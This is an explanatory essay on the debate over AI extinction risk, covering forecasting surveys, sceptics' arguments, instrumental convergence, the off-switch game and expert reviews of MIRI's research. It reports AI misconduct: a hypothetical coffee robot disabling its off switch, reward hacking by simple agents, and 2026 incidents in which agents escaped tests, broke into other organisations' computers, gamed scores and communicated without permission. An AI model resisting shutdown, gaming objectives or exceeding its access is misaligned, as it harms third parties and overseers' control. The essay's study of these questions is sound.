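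A LEAP report author replied that "best matching" also covers progress slower than the slow scenario, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. He defended the choice of three scenarios as a compromise that kept the survey short. The institute accepted the second complaint and corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction doesn't affect the figures for catastrophe, because LEAP asked for those as probabilities.

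### Whether accuracy carries over to unprecedented events

Superforecasters earn their title on questions that resolve quickly. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in one competition comparing them with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days. They also cite research by a group including the psychologist Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the adversarial collaboration. It found that on some questions, experts' 25-year forecasts were much worse than their forecasts for two years or less, but still better than simple base rates. A forecast for 2100 looks about three times as far ahead as the 25-year forecasts and concerns something that has never happened.

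Commenters on the collaboration disagreed about how much a good forecasting record should count. One thought that an argument that fails to persuade a group of smart people with a record of accurate prediction is probably not good enough to overcome the general unreliability of long arguments about the future. This would be more convincing if accurate forecasters were known to be less worried, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-range accuracy and views on long-term risks in the 2022 tournament were all close to zero. Only 38 questions were scored, so the analysis could have missed a modest link, but the results so far give neither camp much support.

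Waiting until 2100 will not settle the disagreement either. There is only one AI to observe, and humanity's survival would favour the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent estimate over the AI experts' 3 per cent by only 1.03 to 1 (0.9962 ÷ 0.97). Extinction would leave nobody to compare the forecasts. Survival would be stronger evidence if there were a hundred separate technologies, each as dangerous as AI. The chance of no extinction would then be about 5 per cent on the AI experts' estimate (0.97^100) and about 68 per cent on the superforecasters', so survival would favour the superforecasters by about 14 to 1.

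*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a way around this. In a new project involving Tetlock, AI forecasters predict disasters of many sizes, from a thousand deaths upwards, because people can observe the smaller ones and perhaps learn something about the larger. That helps only if people who are right about small disasters also tend to be right about large ones. LEAP's superforecasters gave the smaller disaster a higher probability than the experts did and the enormous one a lower probability. If AI kills 50 people next year, that will be slight evidence in the superforecasters' favour, but very little evidence about who is right on extinction.

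AI systems also provide some evidence that forecasting skill can be narrow. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, they now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But when the institute tested such systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. The search for cruxes depends entirely on answers to conditional questions, and the people who gave those answers have track records mostly on ordinary ones.

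Some critics would discard the extinction figures altogether. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the figures are not based on any validated method and that policymakers should not treat them like other forecasts. One of its two writers nevertheless advises LEAP, since the objection applies only to existential risk estimates. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that forecasts differ so widely because "we are clueless". She also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the numbers provide little information about the world.

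The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent. If he does, the experts will again have predicted the speed of AI progress more accurately. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected powerful AI within the century, and his affirmation would not test their reasons for thinking that people would survive it.

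## Arguments that loss of control is unlikely or should not come first

The sceptics on forecasting panels argue mostly out of public view, so the objections people hear tend to come from a few prominent scientists and writers. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was chief AI scientist at Meta. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thinks AI is already doing harm but calls the end-of-the-world scenarios fantasies. These critics reject different premises of the argument for existential risk, so a good answer to one may not address another's objection.

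### Whether language models lead to superhuman AI

Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots and AI agents, first learn to predict the next piece of a text. In September 2026 the French site Alliancy reported that LeCun considers them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence because text leaves out most of what people and animals learn by moving about in the world. He thinks a capable system needs an internal model of how the world responds to its actions, and his new company, AMI Labs, is trying to build one.

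LeCun's best-known mathematical argument against language models has not held up well. A model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. Suppose each token has an independent chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and later tokens cannot correct the error. An answer of *n* tokens is then right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 0.1 per cent, that probability is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01 per cent for 10,000, so long chains of reasoning should almost always fail.

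The arithmetic is correct, but newer models check and revise their work, so an early mistake need not be final. Very long reasoning is evidently possible. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and a month later it released hundreds more mathematical manuscripts. Even a sceptic such as the Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman accepts that many of the claimed results are correct.

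One of LeCun's more concrete predictions was wrong. In a 2022 podcast interview, he said that no model trained on text, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. Later language models answered such questions easily. He could still fairly say that describing a push is much easier than controlling a robot's hand.

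Marcus was just as dismissive when GPT-3 was the leading language model. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he said people should stop putting all their attention on such models, which he did not think were the answer to general or trustworthy AI. He also predicted that the problem of toxic output would never be solved. His doubts about trustworthiness remain reasonable, since developers still cannot guarantee how a model will behave. But five years later these models can do research mathematics, which few people who took his advice would have expected.

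Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, writes that machines are not superintelligent yet, "though presumably" they will be eventually. His case against extinction therefore can't rest on AI never becoming superintelligent.

Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, makes a more careful objection that accounts for recent results. He distinguishes between human-directed improvements to parts of an AI system and a process that keeps improving itself without people. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved by playing against itself, but people had designed its learning method. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. Klainerman argues that none of these systems comes close to demonstrating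 an intelligence explosion.

He compares the task to making life from ordinary chemicals. In seventy years, biologists have produced many of the components, but they cannot get them to sustain one another as they do in a living cell. He thinks an AI that could improve itself indefinitely would be even harder to make, because nothing like it exists in nature to copy.

Klainerman also doubts that training can produce new concepts. AI systems improve on objectives that people supply, such as predicting the next token or writing faster code, and he asks what objective would have led a machine to discover calculus or evolution. He compares two advances in algebra. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois later explained when such equations can be solved this way, by studying the symmetries of their solutions. Galois's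 ideas transformed mathematics, while mathematicians largely forgot Abel's original proof. Klainerman thinks AI has so far produced work like Abel's, and that this doesn't show it can do work like Galois's.

This is a good argument against treating a run of proofs as evidence that machines will soon surpass people at everything, but it is less convincing as an argument about danger. A system that never has an original idea but combines known methods far faster than people can might still be able to break into computers or run a company. The comparison with biology is also weak, because a program is much easier to copy than a cell.

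Klainerman's condition about human direction also allows systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine to propose and test changes without a person approving each one, as long as people set the objectives and the tests, as he explains in a note. If people keep setting the goals while AI does most of the work, research could accelerate a great deal without meeting his definition of autonomy.

The question about new concepts should become easier to judge soon. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, including at proposing conjectures and useful definitions. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible. If mathematicians start building theories on definitions that an AI system proposed, that would show Klainerman was wrong about the point he cares about most.

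### The 2019 exchange about coffee and domination

LeCun's main objection is about AI's goals, and it would apply even to very capable AI. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not produce a drive for domination, "any more than horns do". They argued that some social animals evolved that drive, and that people don't have to build it into machines. LeCun added that orangutans, which are intelligent but solitary, don't try to dominate one another.

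LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others argued with him. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell replied by describing a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it fetches the coffee, and the robot has a button that disables the person.

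Suppose that the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and that the chance of being switched off is *p*. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected value is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button and loses nothing by doing so, its expected value is 1. It will therefore press the button whenever *p* is above zero. Russell argued that the robot needs no hatred, ambition or survival instinct to do this.

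LeCun said he fully understood this but that it mattered only if people were clever enough to build such a machine and "ridiculously stupid" enough to give it no safeguards. The same calculation illustrates his point. If the robot receives a penalty *c* for pressing the button, pressing is worth 1 − *c*, and the robot presses only if *p* is greater than *c*. A penalty of 1 or more removes the incentive.

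Both men were right about the toy case. They disagreed about whether designers will foresee every harmful route to a goal, and an example of Zador's shows why foreseeing them all is difficult. He argued that killing people would rarely be a robot's best plan, since an all-powerful robot could just as well put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. A penalty for harming people would not prevent the robot from putting up the force field.

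LeCun offered five reasons not to worry, some of which the others answered directly.

| LeCun's reason | Reply |
|---|---|
| Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to preserve itself | This works for tasks that end. Another participant, Elliot Olds, gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market |
| Only a very stupid designer would leave out safeguards | Russell: Facebook had rewarded clicks, which it later recognised as the wrong objective |
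| Designers can add new terms when bad behaviour appears | Bengio: as systems grow more powerful, mistakes cost more and leave less time to react |
| Even a superintelligent machine is open to physical attack | Nobody answered this directly, but software that runs in many places is hard to attack |
| A second AI built only to stop the first would win | Bengio, interpreting Russell: the defender would be armed and could have the wrong goals too |

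The argument depends mostly on the second reason, because the others are mainly ways to recover if it fails. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that if the United States and China race to build superior AI, both will be tempted to cut corners on safety. Even a sensible designer may leave out a safeguard if a rival is about to release first.

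LeCun also claimed that threats to humanity's existence "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell gave climate change as a counterexample, since nobody founded oil companies to endanger people. LeCun treated this as a problem of law and economics, which he said societies have always handled by changing the rules when something goes wrong. He thought correcting machines would be easier because engineers can edit their objectives directly. Bengio agreed that this was an advantage.

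By the end, Bengio thought the dispute might be about how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, and Russell did not. If failure killed everyone, a 0.1 per cent chance of it would mean an expected loss of about eight million lives. But LeCun never gave the 99.9 per cent figure, and nobody in the exchange gave a reason to think the chance was 99.9 per cent rather than 90.

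*Review of debate on instrumental convergence between LeCun*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, concludes that few participants changed their minds and that the thread could confuse a newcomer. The thread is still useful as a record of what LeCun thought would make the question worth discussing. He said that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could find new strategies for its objective in the real world. He thought that until there was a visible path to one, they were arguing about "the sex of angels". AI agents now pursue objectives in the real world and find strategies that nobody gave them, so by his standard the discussion is no longer premature.

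### The inference that Thorstad rejects

David Thorstad's objection is better than LeCun's because it doesn't depend on designers being sensible. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, starts from Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence and separates claims that people often run together:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve in a wide range of situations.
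- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The argument for existential risk depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that an agent will seek enough power to disempower everyone. Thorstad says that the argument's defenders typically argue for Goal Realization, the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals, and have not justified the inference from one to the other. An agent might not seek power that would help it, or might seek some without seeking enough to disempower everyone.

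He uses himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Most people want some money, few would rob for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An AI system could likewise find power useful but care more about other things.

An obvious objection is that an AI with the wrong goals wouldn't have those scruples. Thorstad replies that "wrong goals" is too broad a category. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea has the wrong goals, but it threatens no one. The argument for loss of control works only if the AI gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or values something else so highly that the gain outweighs the disempowerment. He finds no good argument that training will produce either kind of AI.

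Training has certainly gone wrong in some cases. Researchers rewarded one agent for seeing as few tomatoes in need of water as possible, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

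This conversation is poor evidence of what a powerful agent would do. It shows that the model could recognise the right answer to an ethical question, which nobody disputes. Soares and Fallenstein had argued that a system could understand its makers' intentions perfectly and still not share them. To find out whether a model acts on the reasons it gives, someone has to observe it pursuing a goal when cheating would help.

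Thorstad's criticism of the mathematical arguments is more successful. The best known is a set of theorems by Alexander Turner and four colleagues, including Rohin Shah, from 2021. They define the power of a state *s*, roughly, as how well the agent can expect to do from there:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards. *γ*, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. E is an average over the different rewards the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when *γ* is close to 1.

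Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Agents therefore tend to keep their options open. Shutdown leaves no options, so most shuffles favour avoiding it. In a simplified case, an agent must choose one of four states to stay in permanently, including shutdown. If the states are randomly assigned four different rewards, the agent avoids shutdown three quarters of the time, because one of the other three states has the highest reward.

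Thorstad first objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as seizing control. On this definition of power, an agent that wants to save whales gains power whenever it becomes better able to save them. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that their agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense.

He then imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are three others, the highest reward falls in Dreamland 97 per cent of the time, and by the same reasoning most agents would choose to go there. Either engineers can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the argument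 about shutdown fails too.

The last objection is that agents do not get their values at random. In Thorstad's example, he values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but his upbringing made him very unlikely to have them. Adding more crimes to the list would create many more bad sets of values without making him more likely to become a criminal. Similarly, an AI system's values depend on how people train it, and the theorems do not model training.

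These objections show that the theorems cannot prove that AI will try to take over, but they do not show that training will produce safe values. Thorstad works through only the original version, and expects his points to carry over to later ones, including a theorem about trained agents. Experiments are then needed to find out how an AI system behaves when it has something to gain from power. The risk could still be substantial even if Thorstad is right that the leading arguments fall short. He thinks that policies on such a scale need a strong argument. Someone who thinks that companies should have to show that their systems are safe would put the burden of proof on the other side.

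*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes a smaller part of the thesis, the claim that a rational agent will protect its present goals from change. It argues that rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means only to goals it has, so an agent that drops a goal has not failed to do what rationality requires. Even if this is right, most of the danger remains, because an agent that is switched off before it fetches the coffee fails at a goal it still has.

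### Switching the system off

Most people who first hear about the danger ask why nobody would switch the system off. LeCun's point about physical attack is a version of this objection. He noted that a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. Optimists in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* add that even a very strong AI would be easy to stop because it would need people to build and control things in the physical world.

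Russell replies that a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", and that a more capable robot is more likely to find a way to protect itself from its off switch. He wants designers to stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead build ones that are unsure what people want. He does not conclude that shutdown is impossible.

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues showed how this would help, in a paper called *The Off-Switch Game*. As an illustration, suppose that a machine is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to its owner. If it acts at once, the average result is 2, and if it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it proposes the action and leaves its switch alone, the owner will allow the action when it is good and stop the machine when it is bad, for an average of 5. More generally, if *u* is the action's unknown value to the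 owner,

E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0).

The left side is the machine's expected value if it lets the owner decide, and the right side is the highest expected value it can get by deciding alone. The machine therefore does at least as well with the switch as without it.

This depends on the owner being a good judge. If the owner often makes mistakes, the machine may do better by ignoring them, and if it becomes certain of *u*, it gains nothing from letting the owner decide. Russell has shown that a machine could have a reason to accept being switched off, but developers would have to build it that way. People who object that we can simply pull the plug assume that developers don't need to do this.

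Shutting down an AI system also becomes more disruptive as people rely on it more. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times that people are "handing over more and more power" to AI as it automates the economy, including decisions about whom to kill in war. A government might hesitate to switch off a system that runs its power grid or its army, even if it could.

### From losing control to extinction

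Marcus argues that even someone who grants that machines are superintelligent and want to take over still has to explain how that would lead to the death of every human being. He says he has never seen anyone from the worried side address this with sophistication. He thinks the best attempt is Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but he finds its account of the extinction itself weak and unconvincing.

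The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) describes how researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, studied three routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. They found that extinction "cannot be ruled out" but that anyone attempting it would have to overcome significant constraints. One of the researchers, Michael Vermeer, calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because each depends on critical assumptions that nobody can test.

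Defenders of the argument usually reply that a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a champion without knowing which moves will beat them. This is partly fair, but the player knows the champion's record, and there is no record of superintelligent machines fighting humanity. People are also numerous and widely spread, which makes humanity harder to wipe out than to defeat.

But existential risk also includes a permanent loss of human power, which would not require a machine to find and kill everyone. Marcus's September essay answers Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had said on television that the human species might not exist in five years. Marcus makes a good case against that claim, but his argument gives much less reason to think that people would still be running the world in fifty years.

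### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a broader alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet. A "normal" technology in this sense can still be important. Electricity changed almost everything, but it did so over decades, and people stayed in charge.

They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. A program may do brilliantly in tests but have no power until someone gives it access to bank accounts, machinery or the authority to make decisions. People can limit that access, monitor what the program does and build in automatic stops, as they do with other dangerous technology. A system that badly misunderstood instructions would show this in minor jobs, and nobody would then trust it with an important one.

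They also expect AI to spread slowly. Researchers first have to invent a method, then companies have to turn it into a working product, and other organisations have to change how they operate to use it. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Hospitals and banks will want evidence that AI is safe, and regulators will require it. Even a sudden advance in a laboratory would take years to reach most of the economy, giving people time to notice problems.

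Narayanan and Kapoor favour a policy of resilience. Because nobody can forecast AI reliably, they support measures that would help in many possible futures, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better defences against hacking and disease. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few approved companies, arguing that this would concentrate power and create single points of failure while doing little to stop determined misuse.

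The claim about slow adoption is probably right for hospitals, but loss of control could begin inside an AI company. The company can adopt its own coding agents immediately, and those agents already have access to a lot of computing power. Slow adoption elsewhere doesn't help much if the company loses control of a system before selling it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted, in a claim that is easier to check, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections. AI systems have since matched the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, so the prediction now looks doubtful, though it has not yet failed.

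### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics are less concerned with the size of the risk than with the problems people neglect while discussing it. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models that popularized the phrase "stochastic parrots". In March 2023, more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors responded that the letter focused on imaginary powerful minds and ignored what companies were already doing. They named the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of other people's data, the proliferation of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

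People who agree on little else make similar complaints. In the 2019 exchange, Zador called killer robots "a distraction from much more serious issues". The Los Angeles Times column mentions lost jobs and the environmental damage from data centres. It also describes an American air strike on a primary school in Iran that killed as many as 180 people, and says the military had relied on AI to choose the target. Klainerman thinks the urgent dangers are that people will use AI to concentrate power, manipulate others, escape responsibility or exercise force. According to *Está delirando*, a report on LeCun's interview in the Argentine outlet El Destape, he worries more that large companies will shape regulation to protect themselves from new competitors.

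The critics are right that these harms are real, but that does not show that talk of extinction makes people care less about them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

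This is good evidence about ordinary readers, at least shortly after they see a headline, but little evidence about legislators, journalists and donors, who have limited time and money and may have to choose between risks. For example, a government office with ten specialists cannot assign all ten to both discrimination and superintelligence.

California provides weak evidence that fear of extinction does not push all other issues off legislators' agenda. During the alarm over extinction in September 2026, the state's governor signed bills on independent checks of AI systems, according to the Los Angeles Times explainer, but also one to protect children from addictive features on online platforms. Lawmakers were also advancing bills on AI in the workplace and on data centres, although nobody knows what they would have passed without the alarm.

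Marcus complains instead that a decade of talk about doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. He says each new warning brings in billions more from investors. He offers no evidence that the warnings caused the investment, and the companies' products are a more obvious explanation. LeCun believes almost the opposite about the warnings' overall effect on the companies, and calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

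Marcus is not against precaution. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports that he signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause but not the later one-sentence statement about extinction. He also asked why people who really believed AI posed an existential risk were working on it at all. Many measures would serve both camps. Independent audits, for example, could find discrimination as well as dangerous abilities. The camps conflict more over research funding, because a study of how superintelligent agents might reason does little for someone a hiring program has wrongly rejected.

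Whether future risks should come first also depends on how likely they are. Someone convinced by the leading arguments for expecting an AI catastrophe would put AI first, but Thorstad points out that if those arguments are weak, poverty, global health and climate change deserve relatively more attention.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models, like OpenAI's agents, had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers. Newport (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?* that the Associated Press called the OpenAI incident a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had long warned of an existential threat. The incidents rule out one objection to research on escape-proof test environments. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens recalls that some people had dismissed such research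 a year earlier as guarding against "a sci-fi eventuality".

The main sceptics answered that people were to blame. LeCun told Forlini that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Forlini reports that he also called the test environments leaky and "horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable". According to the Los Angeles Times column, OpenAI had deliberately turned off safeguards that would have stopped the attack. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute blamed "the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions".

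They seem to be right about the blame, but this answer weakens LeCun's earlier position. In 2019 he argued that the danger would arise only if designers were unbelievably stupid or rather incompetent, which he considered far-fetched. In 2026 he blames the incidents on incompetent designers at leading companies. Good design might well have prevented the incidents, but a safety argument that relies on good design needs some reason to expect good design. Olson (2026) reports in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that OpenAI had spotted warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them, which makes the problem worse.

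Critics also objected to how people told the story. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a popular account in which the agents built "civilizations", conspired and sacrificed themselves for one another. Marcus (2026) reports in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* that the neuroscientist Anil Seth called it dangerously misleading. Seth did grant that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things". Olson points out that OpenAI's own investigation found more ordinary causes: the agents looked for ways to score well without doing the task as intended, persisted to an extreme and communicated without permission. According to Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient*, the agents had neither ambition nor loyalty and were just pursuing the goal they had been given.

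Patel's language does encourage people to imagine feelings for which there is no evidence. But if the agents broke into a company without ambition, an AI system can do serious harm without a drive to dominate. Russell had already made this point about the coffee robot, and LeCun's comparison with horns does not answer it.

Thorstad's position holds up better. The agents sought access they did not have because it would help with their task, which fits what he calls Goal Pursuit, but nothing in the incidents suggests that they sought permanent control over humanity. His argument from moral understanding looks weaker, because the agents' language models could presumably have explained why breaking into another company is wrong, as GPT-4o did about the tumours, and that did not stop them. The safeguards were switched off, though, so the tests are a poor guide to how often such models would do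 this in normal use.

The incidents count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because an AI system that can break into computers can gain power that nobody chose to give it. Limits on access therefore work only as well as the security behind them. The incidents also support the resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, because good defences make a company safer whether the attacker is a person, an AI system or a person using one.

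Marcus's question about annihilation remains unanswered, since breaking into a company is very far from killing everyone. LeCun's explanation, bad design, will be easier to test. If companies rebuild their test environments to a standard that independent security experts accept and agents still escape, bad design alone will no longer explain the escapes.

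## Expert reviews of MIRI's research and MIRI's own later verdict

Public arguments about AI mostly concern the danger itself, and few address MIRI's mathematical research. The funders MIRI approached had to examine that research more closely. In 2016, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which later paid for the debates between sceptics and worried forecasters, carried out the most thorough review. Its reviewers were mostly unimpressed. MIRI has since stopped doing the research they reviewed, though not because of their criticisms.

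### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, did not recommend donating to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. The institute hoped to develop a theory of "Friendliness" that would let programmers give a superintelligent system a goal it could safely pursue without limit. Karnofsky thought this work would most likely have no effect. If it did change the risk of human extinction, he expected it to raise the risk.

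His main worry was that nobody could test such a theory before everything depended on it. Even if the institute had a formal argument that its AI's goal was safe, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it, he would still have put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai about cryptography, where researchers prove that a scheme is secure and others later find a mistake in the proof or an omission in the definition of "secure". Cryptographers still make these mistakes after decades of practice, which the builders of the first superintelligent system would not have.

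Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine. Google Maps compares possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. He called such a program a tool and described the difference as one of two steps:

1. Both a tool and an agent work out which action would do most to increase some quantity, given the data they have.
2. The agent carries out the action. The tool shows the user the action and its likely consequences.

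If programmers can write these steps separately, they can leave out the instruction to act. He argued that a very intelligent tool would have no reason to deceive anyone and could help people work out how to build a safe agent, which would make any earlier theory of Friendliness obsolete. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

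Karnofsky's remaining criticisms were about the organisation. He said it had few impressive endorsements, published little for its size and seemed to believe, without much evidence, that its staff were unusually rational. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22 per cent of that year's budget. Some supporters told him that the stakes justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny. He rejected this argument and noted that the institute's most prominent people did too.

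Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, read a draft and said the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. In a long reply on tools, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the step of showing the user a plan hides much of the difficulty. If the machine recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will work, so they have to take the answer on trust. If programmers instead reward the machine for answers that people understand and like, the reward favors answers that please people, whether or not they are true. Designing a safe tool would therefore take much the same skills as designing a safe agent.

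Yudkowsky also denied that tools are the natural form of software. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and a trading program places orders without a person approving each one, because waiting for approval would take too long.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were both partly right. For years the most capable language models were tools in Karnofsky's sense, since they wrote answers and people decided what to do with them. Companies then connected the same models to browsers, email and code, because a program that only gives advice leaves its user with most of the work. Karnofsky was right that a system could give advice without acting on it, but commercial pressure of the kind Yudkowsky described gave developers a reason to add the ability to act. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He argued that developers reckless enough to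 do so would not bother with a theory of Friendliness either, and it is still fair to ask MIRI whether they would.

### The 2016 review

By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy. He and two programme officers, Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey, had to decide how much to give MIRI. They found few people clearly qualified to judge its research, which did not belong to any one academic subfield, so they set up their own review.

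MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured work by newer staff, because the grant would mostly have paid for new researchers. It also avoided older work that might have involved Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers. The others were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of Anthropic. Two advisers reviewed each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, though it lists only seven external reviews.

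Beckstead asked the outsiders how good the argument was, how new the results were, how hard they were to get, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning. Only the advisers had to judge whether the work would reduce the danger from AI, and they also had to say how much progress the results made on MIRI's own agenda. Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, to predict them.

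| Result | Subject | Soares's forecast for outsiders: good / middling / bad | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Software for checking proofs that can reason about systems like itself | 10% / 65% / 25% | Technically impressive |
| "Optimal Predictors" (unfinished draft) | Estimating answers that are too costly to compute | 25% / 35% / 40% | Very mixed |
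| "Inductive Coherence" | Probabilities for mathematical claims that respect the logical links between them | 20% / 60% / 20% | Unimpressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Learning to predict when the answers may arrive very late | 8% / 57% / 35% | Unimpressed |
| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Combining the aims of the previous two | None | No outside review; Christiano and Dewey judged a presentation |

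Overall, the reviewers considered the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". After consulting its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the work as a whole to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have got much further in the same time.

They also generally doubted that solving the problems on the agent foundations agenda would be crucial for reducing the danger, although some thought it would help if anyone could do it. They agreed most strongly that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Half of that period has now passed, and deep learning has produced all of today's leading systems.

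The advisers had their own view of what safety research should look like. According to MIRI (2016), all four had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which described research problems closer to the machine learning of the time. That may have inclined them against MIRI's approach, but it also meant they took the danger seriously and had thought about how to reduce it. Christiano had thought about the subject longest and was usually the most optimistic about MIRI's work, which Open Philanthropy took as a reason to doubt its own low opinion of that work.

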